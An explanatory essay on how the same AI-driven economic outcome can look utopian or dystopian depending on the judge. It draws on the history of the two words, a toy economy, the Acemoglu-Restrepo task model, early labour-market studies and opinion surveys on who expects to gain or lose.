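# Whose Future Counts as Good: How One AI Outcome Can Be a Utopia to Some and a Dystopia to Others

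## What does it mean to call an AI future good?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence, such as translating a contract, reading a medical scan or writing software. These systems can increase what an economy produces. They can also change who receives it, because a firm that replaces staff with software pays the software's owners instead. Two people may therefore expect the same AI future and disagree on whether to welcome it. Economists study one part of that disagreement by measuring who gains and who loses from a technology. Philosophers study another by asking whether a future can be better overall, and not only better for some of the people in it. The usual words for the extreme verdicts are utopia, a future in which life is very good, and dystopia, one in which it is very bad.

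### Where the two words come from

In 1516, the English lawyer and statesman Thomas More published *Utopia*, a book about an imaginary island with admirable laws. The name joins the Greek *ou-*, "not", to *topos*, "place", but readers can also hear the Greek *eu*, "good", which makes it mean "good place" (Thomas More Studies, 2023). More originally called the book *Nusquama*, which is Latin for "no place".

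The pun appears in the book's front matter, in a short poem spoken by the island. In the translation in More's *Utopia & Selected Epigrams* (2020), the ancients called the island Utopia because so few people lived there, but it now rivals Plato's city and deserves the name Eutopia, or "good place". The poem appeared in all four of the original editions that More helped publish, according to a note in The Open Utopia's *Anemolius, a Short Meter of Utopia*. It is credited to Anemolius, whose name comes from the Greek for "windy". The claim that the island is a good place therefore comes from the island itself, in a poem credited to the nephew of its chief admirer, Hythloday, the fictional traveller who describes it to More.

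The word "dystopia" owes its fame to the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who used it as a member of Parliament when the House of Commons debated Ireland on 12 March 1868. The state church in Ireland was Protestant, but most of the population was Catholic. Ministers had hinted that they might pay for a Catholic hierarchy as well and let the Protestant one keep its money. Mill, whose opponents often called him Utopian, said the ministers had now joined him, but that the word was too complimentary for them. Hansard's *Adjourned Debate*, the official record, shows him calling them "dys-topians, or cacotopians" instead. He explained that people call something Utopian when it is too good to be practicable, whereas this plan was "too bad to be practicable". The wording is fairly trustworthy, since Mill recalled correcting the newspaper report for Hansard in a letter quoted in an editor's note to his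 collected works.

The word "dystopia" is older than Mill's use of it. Younge's *Utopia or, Apollo's golden days*, a Dublin poem of 1747, names an unhappy island "Dustopia". *The Gentleman's Magazine* reprinted the verses in 1748 with the modern spelling and the gloss "an unhappy country", as correspondents on the American Dialect Society's mailing list worked out in a thread that includes O'Toole (2022), *Antedating of "Dystopia"*. Jeremy Bentham proposed a similar term, "cacotopia", in 1818 for the seat of the worst government.

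In both famous cases, a single verdict would fit nearly everybody. William Budé, a scholar whose 1517 letter prefaces More's book, praised the island first for its "equality of goods and evils between citizens". Mill's bad plan was one that England and Scotland would refuse to fund and the Catholic clergy would refuse to accept. But the same speech also describes a harder case, in which members of Parliament were comforting themselves with statistics of Irish improvement. Mill granted that there might have been some material progress, but said that discontent was nearly universal and that the landowners would be the last to find out.

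### One outcome, three groups

A hypothetical society of 100 people illustrates the harder case. As AI spreads through its economy, incomes change as follows, in units adjusted for price changes.

| Group | Number of people | Income of each before AI | Income of each after AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | 10 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Professionals | 35 | 80 | 100 |
| Other workers | 55 | 40 | 30 |

Total income more than doubles, while most people lose a quarter of theirs.

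The table describes an outcome, which is a state of the world, without judging it. Someone who says these incomes will arrive by 2040 is making a forecast, and evidence about technology and wages can count against it. Calling the change progress is an evaluation, which doesn't depend on when the change will happen. A person can consistently think the outcome splendid but unlikely, or dreadful but almost certain. People blur this distinction in ordinary talk. Someone who says that AI will bring abundance is both predicting higher output and praising it, so a listener who doubts the praise can end up arguing about the prediction.

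*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that separates forecasts about AI from evaluations. Communication scientists at RWTH Aachen University in Germany surveyed 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public. Each person rated a random 15 of 71 short statements about AI in ten years' time. The questions included how likely each development was and whether the person would consider it positive or negative if it came true. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100, so the figures here are average scores, not percentages of people.

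| "In 10 years, AI …" | Likelihood, experts | Likelihood, public | Value, experts | Value, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys many jobs | +56.5 | +45.7 | +2.9 | −33.5 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24.2 | +18.1 | −50.8 | −45.8 |
| divides society | +43.8 | +42.4 | −78.1 | −40.1 |

On jobs, both groups expect the losses and only the public minds them much. Loss of control gives the opposite pattern: the two groups dislike it about equally, and they disagree on whether it is coming. A divided society is something both expect, and here the experts are the harsher judges. (With 119 experts rating 15 statements each, an expert average rests on roughly 25 ratings, so a gap on any single statement is a rough measure.)

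Among the German public as a group, how likely people find an AI development has almost no relation to how good they find it. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which analyzed the same public sample, found a correlation of 0.054 between the two ratings across the 71 statements, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Criminals misusing AI, for instance, scored +67.7 for likelihood and −66.1 for value. Experts who thought the developments more likely also tended to rate them as better, with a correlation of 0.393 in the data of Brauner and colleagues, against 0.039 among the public. Because an expert's forecast and approval often go together, a listener has to separate them.

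### Good for someone, and good overall

The survey's question about value did not specify for whom an outcome would be positive, so a respondent might have been thinking of her own prospects, society, or both. The ratings of personal risk help a little. On the statement that AI destroys many jobs, experts and the public rated the risk to themselves almost equally (46.4 and 48.7), so the experts' milder verdict does not simply reflect a belief that they are safe. They did, however, think a threat to their own careers less likely than the public did (−28.0 against −17.8). The groups disagreed about benefit, with experts rating the job losses at +13.0 and the public at −13.6, but that question also did not specify to whom the development would be useful.

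Philosophers distinguish between what is good *for* a person and what is good overall. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory*, a claim that something is good for a person is usually a claim about that person's welfare. Welfare, or well-being, is what makes a life valuable for the person living it. Good overall means better all things considered or, in the wording of the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, good from everyone's point of view.

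If income makes lives go better, the outcome in the 100-person society is good for the owners and bad for the fifty-five workers. An owner who says "this is good for me" and a worker who says "this is bad for me" would both be right, and they could agree about everything. They contradict each other only if one calls the outcome good and the other calls it bad without saying for whom.

How good an outcome is for someone can differ from how good that person thinks it is. An owner can take the 1,000 and still think the arrangement unjust. A worker who loses a quarter of her income can think the change worthwhile because she expects the same technology to cure diseases her grandchildren would otherwise have had.

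The "if" about income matters too, because income is only a stand-in for well-being, and how good a stand-in it is depends on what well-being is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts the theories into three families. Hedonists hold that a life goes well through pleasure and the absence of pain, desire theorists that it goes well when people get what they want, and objective list theorists that certain things, perhaps friendship or knowledge, are good for people whether they want them or not. If a professional's pay rises from 80 to 100 but the job changes from practising a skill to checking a machine's work, that person may be worse off overall on an objective list that includes the exercise of skill.

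Not everybody accepts that ethics needs both notions. Abma, in *Good‐For and Good‐Simpliciter*, sets out the debate over whether final value, the value things have as ends, consists in benefiting someone, in being good "simpliciter" (plain good, with no "for"), or comes in both kinds. Hurka (2020), in *Against 'Good For'/'Well-Being', for 'Simply Good'*, argues that "good for" has no evaluative use of its own, and that it either merely describes some natural fact about a person or reduces to "simply good". This seriously challenges the idea that prudence and morality deal with separate kinds of value, but it is less of a threat to the distinction needed here. Even on Hurka's view, one can ask what an outcome does to the lives of the fifty-five and then ask how good the whole outcome is, and the first answer does not settle the second. Whether the second question has a true answer at all is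 a matter for metaethics, the study of what moral claims are.

### Positions and baselines

An evaluator is the person or group judging an AI future. Each evaluator has a position in the economy and society, which consists of their income, occupation, ownership, country and power. The 100-person example reduces this position to a row in a table, which is convenient but much too simple.

Calling an outcome good for someone also involves comparing it with a baseline, because to benefit people is to leave them better off than they would otherwise be. The obvious baseline is life today, and people often adopt it without noticing that they have made a choice. They could instead compare the outcome with a future without AI, which might be richer or poorer than today, or with a future that has the same AI but in which everyone shares the gains.

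With these terms in hand, there are at least four ways for two people to disagree about the society in the table:

1. They make different predictions. One expects the workers to end up on 30, and the other thinks that new jobs will appear and carry them to 60. These two may have identical ideas of what a good society is. The survey's statement on human control looks like a disagreement of this kind.
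2. They receive different shares. Both expect the table to come true, both ask "what does it do for me?", and one is an owner and the other a worker. Better forecasting will not bring them together, since they already agree on the forecast.
3. They use different baselines. A professional on 100 is better off than today, and could easily be worse off than in a future where the owners' gains go to everyone. For a worker the comparison can tip the other way: 30 is a loss against today's 40 and a gain against a future without AI in which the economy shrinks and the same worker earns 20.
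4. They hold different values. Two observers who live elsewhere and have nothing at stake could accept every number and the same baseline, and one would look first at total income while the other looked first at the people with least. A third might care about neither, and object that ten people with such incomes will run the place.

Real disputes mix these, and an observer can rarely identify the mixture from the verdicts alone. For example, both groups expect AI to destroy many jobs, so their different ratings of that outcome could reflect different values or different shares. They could also partly reflect different predictions, because "destroys many jobs" is short enough for people to imagine different outcomes. An expert may picture better work replacing dull work, while a member of the public pictures a closed factory. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that such brief scenarios capture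 quick emotional reactions more than considered judgement, and that their survey did not record people's reasons.

### Two camps?

People may not divide neatly into those who profit from AI and call the future a utopia, and everyone else, who calls it a dystopia. Even the toy society has three groups, and forty-five of its hundred members gain something. The professionals are beneficiaries if they compare themselves with their own past but bystanders if they compare themselves with the owners, and the table doesn't show which comparison they will make. In a real society, one person can also be in several positions at once. A clerk who loses work to software may own a little of the software company through a pension fund, and may also have an illness that a similar program catches early.

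The German data fit the two-camp story badly, though they do not test it directly, because the academic AI experts surveyed are closer to the technology than most people but do not own it. Half of them had also worked in the field for five years or less. Both groups gave the 71 developments a negative average rating, −4.0 among the experts and −19.7 among the public. They ranked the developments in much the same order of value, with a correlation of 0.855, and agreed rather less on which were likely, with a correlation of 0.734. Some of the agreement on value is unsurprising, because the list ranged from "improves our health" to "destroys humanity", and most people would rate those items similarly whatever their position.

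## Do AI's gains and losses fall on different people?

It is a factual question how often AI's gains and losses fall on the same household, as they might for the clerk with the pension fund. Economists have a model and some early data that bear on it. The model implies that automation benefits owners more reliably than workers. The data to mid-2026 show workers in their early twenties falling behind in jobs that AI can partly do, but they don't establish that AI is the reason.

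### How automation changes pay

The model, from the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), treats production as a set of tasks. Making a shirt, for example, takes design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting and sales. Each task is done either by people or by capital, which includes machines and software. The model arranges the tasks along a line so that people's advantage over machines grows from one end to the other. Machines can do the tasks up to a point, *I*, and only people can do the tasks beyond it. The line ends at *N* and always has a length of one. Automation moves *I* up, which leaves people with less of the line. When someone invents new tasks that people do better than machines, *N* moves up and the oldest tasks drop off the other end.

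In the simplest version of the model, every task takes a fixed share of spending. Two equations then describe what workers get:

labour share = *N* − *I*

wage bill = value added × labour share

The labour share is the part of income paid for work. The wage bill is everything employers pay for work, and value added is output minus the cost of bought-in materials. The example below uses invented numbers and starts with an economy where people do 60 of 100 equally important tasks.

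| | Tasks people do | Value added | Wage bill | Income of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 60 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Ten tasks automated, small productivity gain | 50 | 105 | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| Ten tasks automated, large productivity gain | 50 | 130 | 65 | 65 |
| Large gain, then ten new tasks for people | 60 | 130 | 78 | 52 |

The fall from 60 tasks to 50 is the displacement effect, and it always reduces the labour share. The productivity effect works in the other direction. Cheaper production means more output, and more output raises demand for the tasks that people still do. In this example, output has to grow by 20% before workers as a group get back to 60. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the change in the last row the reinstatement effect, because new tasks bring people back into production and restore their share. (New tasks usually raise output as well, which the table ignores.)

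Capital's income rises in every row after the first, though some of it has to pay for the machines. Workers also gain in the third row, but by 8%, compared with 62.5% for capital. The two gain equally, at 30% each, only when the new tasks are added.

Mediocre AI can be worse for workers than brilliant AI. A technology that is only slightly better than the people it replaces displaces as many of them as a much better one, but adds little output to make up for the lost jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo expect the worst results where the replaced workers were low-paid.

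In the more general version of the model, spending can shift between tasks as their prices change, which can slightly raise or lower labour's share of income. Automation still lowers the share in the industry that adopts it. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) describes the effect on wages as the rise in output per worker minus the fall in labour's share of income.

Much depends on whether AI creates new tasks for people, as past technologies did. About half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2015 was in occupations whose job titles or tasks had changed. But Acemoglu and Restrepo also estimate that over the three decades before 2019, the displacement of US workers by automation was stronger than in earlier decades, and their reinstatement through new tasks was considerably weaker. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) simulates an AI economy with and without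 new tasks. The labour share settles at about 40% when no new tasks appear and at about 60% when new tasks fully offset automation. The model assumes that new tasks are exactly as productive as the automated ones, so the two futures differ mainly in who gets the income. Output is slightly lower in the second because workers save less of their income than owners do. These percentages follow from the assumptions and aren't forecasts, but they show how the same technology could divide income very differently.

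The model treats labour as a single bloc, so it doesn't show how gains and losses are divided among workers. The third row's wage bill of 65 could mean a small raise for everybody, but it could equally mean large raises for most people and unemployment for those who used to do the ten automated tasks.

### Ownership and prices

The model divides income between labour and capital, not between people. If everyone owned an equal slice of capital, a falling labour share would move money from each person's payslip to their own dividends. But in *La classe dominante ai tempi dell'intelligenza artificiale*, the economist Branko Milanović and the historian Nils Gilman (2026) report that 60% of US households have negligible income from capital. The share was 79% in Spain, 93% in Colombia and 96% in Peru in 2021. The top 1% of Americans by capital income received almost $100,000 each from it in 2022.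 Milanović (2026) points out in *Three types of literature regarding the world of AI* that if ownership were wider, capital's share could rise without raising inequality.

AI may concentrate ownership further. Most businesses rent AI from a few companies, whereas factories bought their own electrical machinery. Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, warns that these AI providers could become like toll roads, charging the whole economy for access. In that case, even the owners of a bank or law firm that automates its work might pay much of the savings to its AI supplier. Other owners will lose outright because new technology makes old capital worthless, and Milanovic, in *Sketching the new dysto-utopian world with massive presence of artificial intelligence*, expects some former capitalists to join the discontented.

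AI can also hold down wages before it automates anything. In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, Krugman (2026) argues that spending on AI data centres is crowding out investment in housing and factories. Data centres employ very few people for their cost, so this shift reduces the demand for workers. Krugman expects it to slow wage growth and possibly lower real wages, but probably not to cause mass unemployment.

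Falling prices spread the gains more widely, since they benefit even people who own nothing and whose jobs AI doesn't affect. The incomes in the 100-person society were therefore adjusted for price changes. If a worker's pay falls from 40 to 24 while prices fall by 20%, the new pay buys what 30 used to buy.

This channel has mattered a lot in the past. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the value their innovations created in US business between 1948 and 2001. Consumers got most of the rest through lower prices. At that rate, for each dollar an AI company keeps, other people get about $44. But some of those people can still end up worse off. The shipping container cut the cost of loading a ton of cargo from $5.86 to $0.16, and *Robotize this* (Kapanadze, 2026) uses it to show how automation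 enriches society. It also nearly eliminated the dockworker's job. Dockworkers could buy cheaper imports like everyone else, but this was poor compensation for a lost wage.

Nordhaus's figure is also an average over half a century of mostly competitive markets, and a few dominant AI providers might keep a larger share of the gains. For now, businesses aren't planning to cut prices much. Genre and Parpais (2026), of the Banque de France, France's central bank, report on a survey of about 7,000 French firms in early 2026. Of those using generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, 31% had already seen productivity gains. The firms expected larger gains over the next three years, but no significant fall in their selling prices.

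### What has happened to jobs so far

The most detailed evidence comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from the US payroll company ADP on a fixed set of firms that together employ 3.5 to 5 million people. It sorts occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to language models, the technology behind chatbots, and follows employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026.

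Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment among the exposed young workers was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. Older workers show no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed occupations grew by about 10%. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

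The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do a task outright and was flat or rising where they mostly use it as an aid, which fits the task model well.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also report evidence against blaming AI. Without any adjustments, employment of the youngest workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Accounting for how many graduates each occupation employs halves the gap to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers offer two explanations for the role of education. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates' employment, or AI may be affecting graduates in particular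 because language models are good at the written-down knowledge that colleges teach. Exposed and unexposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. The researchers therefore call their results early indicators rather than causal estimates.

In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, a paper on the US National Bureau of Economic Research's conference site, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) looked for harm among workers of all ages. They used online job advertisements and a government household survey to compare occupations with different degrees of exposure to AI as it spread. The results suggest slightly fewer advertisements and slightly more moves out of work in exposed occupations, but none of the estimates differs statistically from zero. The estimates are precise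 enough to rule out anything close to large-scale displacement. American workers nonetheless put their chance of losing their job to AI within two years at 20% on average.

This null result conflicts with the payroll study less than it appears to. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, so an average over all ages can hide what happens to them. Graduates who are never hired also don't count as layoffs. Both teams cite a study of California by Hyman and colleagues. Hartley and colleagues use its data on unemployment claims to support their null result, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention its hints of extra layoffs among exposed graduates.

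Researchers mainly disagree about what caused the fall in early-career jobs in exposed occupations. Leigh reports that in Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found the fall did not come from the firms that adopted chatbots, which is where one would expect the cuts if AI were responsible. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that such comparisons are hard to interpret, because firms that adopt AI already differ from others and because a firm may stop hiring in anticipation of AI it hasn't bought yet. Leigh also mentions research that attributes the fall to remote work, which makes new recruits harder to train, but in the payroll data, adjusting for remote work alone only reduces the gap from 18 points to 15.

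The Canadian findings give the sceptics some support. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to the Head Topics report *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). The French findings are closer to those from the United States. In *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026), the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount.

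Employers' expectations are inconsistent. The French firms that Genre and Parpais surveyed expect AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment within three years. But the Banque de France (2026) reported in May that, in a euro-area survey, the manufacturing and service firms that use AI most intensively tend to expect faster employment growth than others. Both can be true, because a firm that uses AI well may grow by taking customers from firms that then shrink. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a paper from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), concludes that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment. It adds that some firms blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons.

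If AI is responsible for even part of the gap, its first losers are mostly young people who would have been hired in another year, rather than people who had a job and lost it. Workers 15 years older in the same occupations carry on as before. The first losers also aren't the poorest workers. Fortune (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley's economists found highly exposed occupations to be concentrated among college-educated, high-income people in cities.

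### Do novices gain or lose?

Experiments on AI at work, however, seem to show larger gains for less skilled and less educated people. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant trained on past conversations, including those of the firm's best workers. Productivity rose by 15% overall and, according to Leigh, by around 30% among the less skilled and less experienced. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. Leigh also describes an experiment by Cruces and colleagues, who gave nearly 1,200 adults a business problem. Access to AI removed about three-quarters of the performance gap between people with more and less education.

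The study measured how many problems the support agents solved, which need not determine what they earn, so AI may not narrow the differences in pay between workers. The agents also already had jobs, and AI can help novices like them while harming those who are still applying. A firm with a fixed number of calls to answer needs about 13% fewer agent-hours once each agent is 15% faster, and it can save those hours by leaving junior posts empty. Customer service is one of the occupations in which young people's employment has suffered while older workers' has held steady, according to SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute.

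Firms have good reason to welcome an AI shock. Cheap Chinese imports hurt both American manufacturers and their employees. According to Noema's *How The ‘AI Job Shock’ Will Differ From The ‘China Trade Shock’*, an AI shock instead lets a business do the same work with fewer inputs, which helps the business even when it hurts the staff.

### Four classes

Milanović has sketched where this could lead in a rich country. The bottom class is a "surplus population" whose skills nobody needs, living on state payments and cheap entertainment. Above them, a large service-sector working class does the jobs that AI can't do yet, on low to moderate wages and in constant danger of falling into the class below. The third class earns both high salaries and high income from capital. The top class consists of perhaps thousands of extraordinarily rich people. None of these classes corresponds to today's middle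 class, and Milanović expects this society to be politically unstable and largely dystopian.

The evidence is better for the upper half of the sketch than for the lower half. Capital is already highly concentrated, and if its share of income rises, the people who own it will get richer. But the payroll data show no sign of a surplus population. Milanović gives 15 or 20% of the labour force only as an example of a number large enough to cause political trouble, and he says the effects of such a general technology are close to impossible to predict.

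His third class matters most for whether winners and losers are different people. Milanović calls it "homoploutic", from the Greek for "same" and "wealth", and defines it as those who are in the top tenth by labour income, by capital income and by total income. Milanović and Gilman write in *The End Of Upward Mobility* (2026) that it makes up about 3% of Americans, against less than 1% of Mexicans, and has grown steadily since the early 1980s. Members receive about $20,500 a person each year from capital, or more than $80,000 for a family of four. A lawyer in such a family who loses her job to software still has this income, and she probably owns shares in companies that profit from the software. AI's gains and losses therefore fall on the same household in this class, while a well-paid lawyer without the shares has only the loss.

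Milanović's two accounts of this class are hard to reconcile. In the sketch, he thinks the class may grow as its members use their high incomes to buy into the most profitable sectors. In his essay with Gilman, they present AI as a threat to the arrangement in which the same people have held the best jobs and much of the capital. Which account is right depends largely on how soon AI can do the best-paid work and how much members of this class have saved by then.

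### When the gains arrive late

Optimists can fairly answer that such fears have often proved wrong. Kapanadze points out that farming employed 41% of American workers in 1900 and only 2% in 2000, yet the farmhands' descendants found other work. World income per person has grown about fifteenfold since 1820, and working hours in most developed economies have fallen by almost half since the 1870s.

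The early decades of industrialization look much worse. In *Engels' pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen found that in Britain between 1800 and 1840, output per worker rose by 37% and the rate of profit doubled, while real wages stagnated. After the middle of the century, wages and output grew in step. Allen named the period of stagnant wages after Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book described the condition of the English working class. He argues that the new technology raised the demand for capital, so profits rose first, and wages followed only after owners had reinvested enough of those profits.

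Someone who started work at 15 in 1800 was 55 when the pause ended, and the Industrial Revolution had hardly raised their pay. Kapanadze's long-run averages are compatible with this, because a fifteenfold increase over two centuries can include forty bad years at the start. The winners and losers in such a case may be different generations of the same families, and even of the same occupations.

Nobody knows whether AI will bring another pause, or a shorter one. Krugman notes that American workers' share of national income was already falling rapidly before the AI boom, so their wages are not starting from a strong position.

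### Other countries, and people off the payroll

If software takes over the calls at a Manila call centre that serves an American company's customers in Ohio, workers in the Philippines are displaced, while the savings go to the company, its customers and its AI supplier. Leigh thinks cheap machine expertise threatens the strategy of growing through service exports, on which India and the Philippines rely. The United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* (December 2025) warns more broadly that AI could widen the gaps between countries after a long period in which poorer ones had been catching up.

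AI use varies a good deal even among rich countries. Hartley and colleagues found that about 40% or more of workers used generative AI at work in the United States, Ireland, Britain and Australia in 2025, but less than 25% did in Italy, Canada and Japan. Within the United States, nearly half of workers earning above $200,000 used it, compared with about 20% of those earning below $50,000. The Banque de France reports that euro-area countries that have already invested more in AI also plan to invest more in the future. These differences could fade as the tools get cheaper. A country that adopts AI late also avoids some of the losses, though it misses gains. Milanović thinks that less advanced societies might keep a more familiar class structure while the richest societies lose their middle class.

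None of these studies include the data workers who label images and text so that AI systems can learn from them. In January 2023, the journalist Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that workers in Kenya who labelled violent and sexual text for a contractor of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. In the task model, their work counts towards reinstatement because it is a new task that people do better than machines, but a new task can evidently still be a bad job. Whether it leaves the worker better off depends on the baseline, because the pay may beat the local alternatives but still be a tiny share of what the product earns.

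People who live near data centres use the same AI as everybody else, but they also live with the noise, the water use and the strain on the local electricity grid, and the buildings offer few permanent jobs. In *AI Data Centers Are Sending Power Bills Soaring* (2025), Bloomberg's reporters found that wholesale electricity in some areas near data centres cost up to 267% more than five years earlier, though other causes contributed. Local governments can compensate residents by taxing the data centres. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres, gets a large part of its tax revenue from them, so a resident there may put up with the noise but pay less property tax.

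## Who expects to gain from AI, and who expects to lose?

If AI mostly enriches certain people, we would expect them to look forward to it more than others do. Polls support this when they ask people about their own prospects. When they ask about work in general, high and low earners are similarly pessimistic, although AI experts are far more hopeful than everyone else.

### Experts and the public

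*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports two 2024 surveys in which the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organization, asked AI experts and the public many of the same questions. In August, Pew surveyed 5,410 adults from a panel it recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. Between August and October, it surveyed 1,013 experts, defined as people living in the United States who had recently written for or spoken at one of 21 AI conferences.

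| Share who expected AI … | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| to be more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 76% | 24% |
| to be more likely to harm than benefit them personally | 15% | 43% |
| to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| to have a positive effect on medical care | 84% | 44% |
| to have a positive effect on elections | 11% | 9% |
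| to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |

The gap between experts and the public is widest on personal benefit, where a third of the public said they weren't sure. Among the experts, 76% expected to benefit personally but only 56% expected a positive effect on the United States, so at least a fifth expected to benefit themselves without expecting the country to.

These experts are mostly people whose skills the AI boom has made valuable, not the owners from the 100-person society. Two-thirds worked at a college or university, about a fifth at a private company, and 40% were students. Only 12% of the people on Pew's list completed the survey, and Pew couldn't weight their answers to match the whole field because nobody knows its exact makeup. If critics of AI ignored the invitation more often than enthusiasts did, the figures overstate how hopeful experts are.

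Comparing experts with each other is a better test of whether an employer's interests affect their views, because all of them know the technology. Among experts at private companies, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 55% at universities. The sample included only about 210 company experts, so this gap is barely larger than chance could produce. The gap between men and women was much larger, with 63% of male experts and 36% of female experts expecting a positive effect. The women were more worried than the men about bias, misuse of data and inaccurate information. Both groups were about equally worried about job loss, so that concern doesn't explain the gap.

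### Two years later

Americans haven't become more positive about AI since. In February 2026, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) asked 5,119 adults from the same panel what effect AI would have over the next 20 years. About a quarter expected a positive effect on their own lives, and 31% expected a negative one. For society, 40% expected a negative effect and far fewer expected a positive one.

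The share of people who expected AI to harm them personally was 43% in 2024 and 31% in 2026, but these figures aren't directly comparable because the answer options changed. In 2024 people could choose benefit, harm or unsure. In 2026 they could also say the effects would be equally positive and negative, and about three in ten did. Since 2021, Pew has asked a more comparable question every year: whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned or more excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited in June 2026. The figures were 51% and 11% in 2024, and 37% and 18% in 2021.

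Adults under 30 use AI more than older people do, but they were more likely to expect it to harm both society and themselves. *Young Adults' AI Job Anxiety Peaks* (Cross, 2026) reports Pew figures from the June survey in which 73% of them expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% in 2024. This fits their position, since they have most of their careers ahead of them and firms have been hiring fewer young people in exposed occupations. But the rise only made them as pessimistic about jobs as people aged 30 to 64.

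Many Americans seem to expect something like the 100-person society, where output grows but most people don't share in it. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports an index that the news site Axios and the polling firm CivicScience built from an October 2026 survey of more than 7,300 adults. Overall sentiment was mildly negative, at 42 on a scale from 0 to 100. Respondents expected AI to grow the economy but didn't expect it to create jobs.

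### One's own job and everyone else's

Experts and the public differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of money. Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) gives results by income and education. Groundwork, a progressive economic-policy group, commissioned Ipsos to survey 1,533 American adults in the workforce from 11 to 16 June 2026, with a margin of error of 2.7 percentage points. About half (51%) thought widespread use of AI at work would only or mostly benefit business owners and executives. Only 6% thought most or all of the benefits would go to workers, and one in seven thought nobody would benefit.

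People's expectations for their own jobs differed clearly by education, income and race. Among workers with a college degree, 46% believed AI would help them and improve their job, compared with 19% of those with a high-school education. One in ten people earning less than $50,000 expected AI to replace their job altogether, twice the share among high earners. Black workers were three times as likely as white workers to expect this (12% against 4%). Unemployed people were more likely than employed people to say AI was already having a negative effect on their line of work (41% against 27%).

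The differences disappeared when respondents were asked about work in general. Two-thirds expected AI to make work worse, by eliminating jobs and putting workers under more pressure, rather than better, by taking over repetitive tasks and helping with hard ones. Groundwork reports that this view was consistent across race, gender, education and income. If about two-thirds of graduates held it, at least one graduate in eight must have expected AI to improve their own job but make work worse overall.

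A comfortable position seems to make people more hopeful about themselves without improving their view of the overall outcome. The two questions don't match exactly, though. The general one combines job losses with pressure at work, so it would have been hard to answer for someone who expected fewer but more pleasant jobs. Groundwork also campaigns on inequality, so it had reason to ask who would get the gains. Someone who had never thought about it might readily agree that bosses will get most of them.

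### Education, use and fear

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has the opposite interest, but its own survey found plenty of worry. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over from its online panel in November and December 2025 for the first wave of Anthropic's Public Record series (Anthropic, 2026). From a list of 20 possible harms, respondents picked those that concerned them personally and rated each on a five-point scale. Job loss ranked first, with 64% at least "somewhat worried", a figure that includes a good deal of mild unease.

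This fear rises with education. People with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 percentage points more likely to worry about job loss than people with no more than a high school education. The pattern would be reversed if people simply expected AI to be good for the well-off. Anthropic's explanation is that AI can already do more of the work educated people do. The graduates in Groundwork expected AI to improve their jobs, but that is compatible with fearing job loss. A translator may find that AI makes her work much easier and still doubt that anyone will employ her in ten years.

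However, people who used AI more were less fearful. Of those who used it at work every day, 54% worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who never used it. This makes the education result more surprising, because graduates use AI more than others yet are more fearful. The gap between education levels might well be larger among people who use AI equally often.

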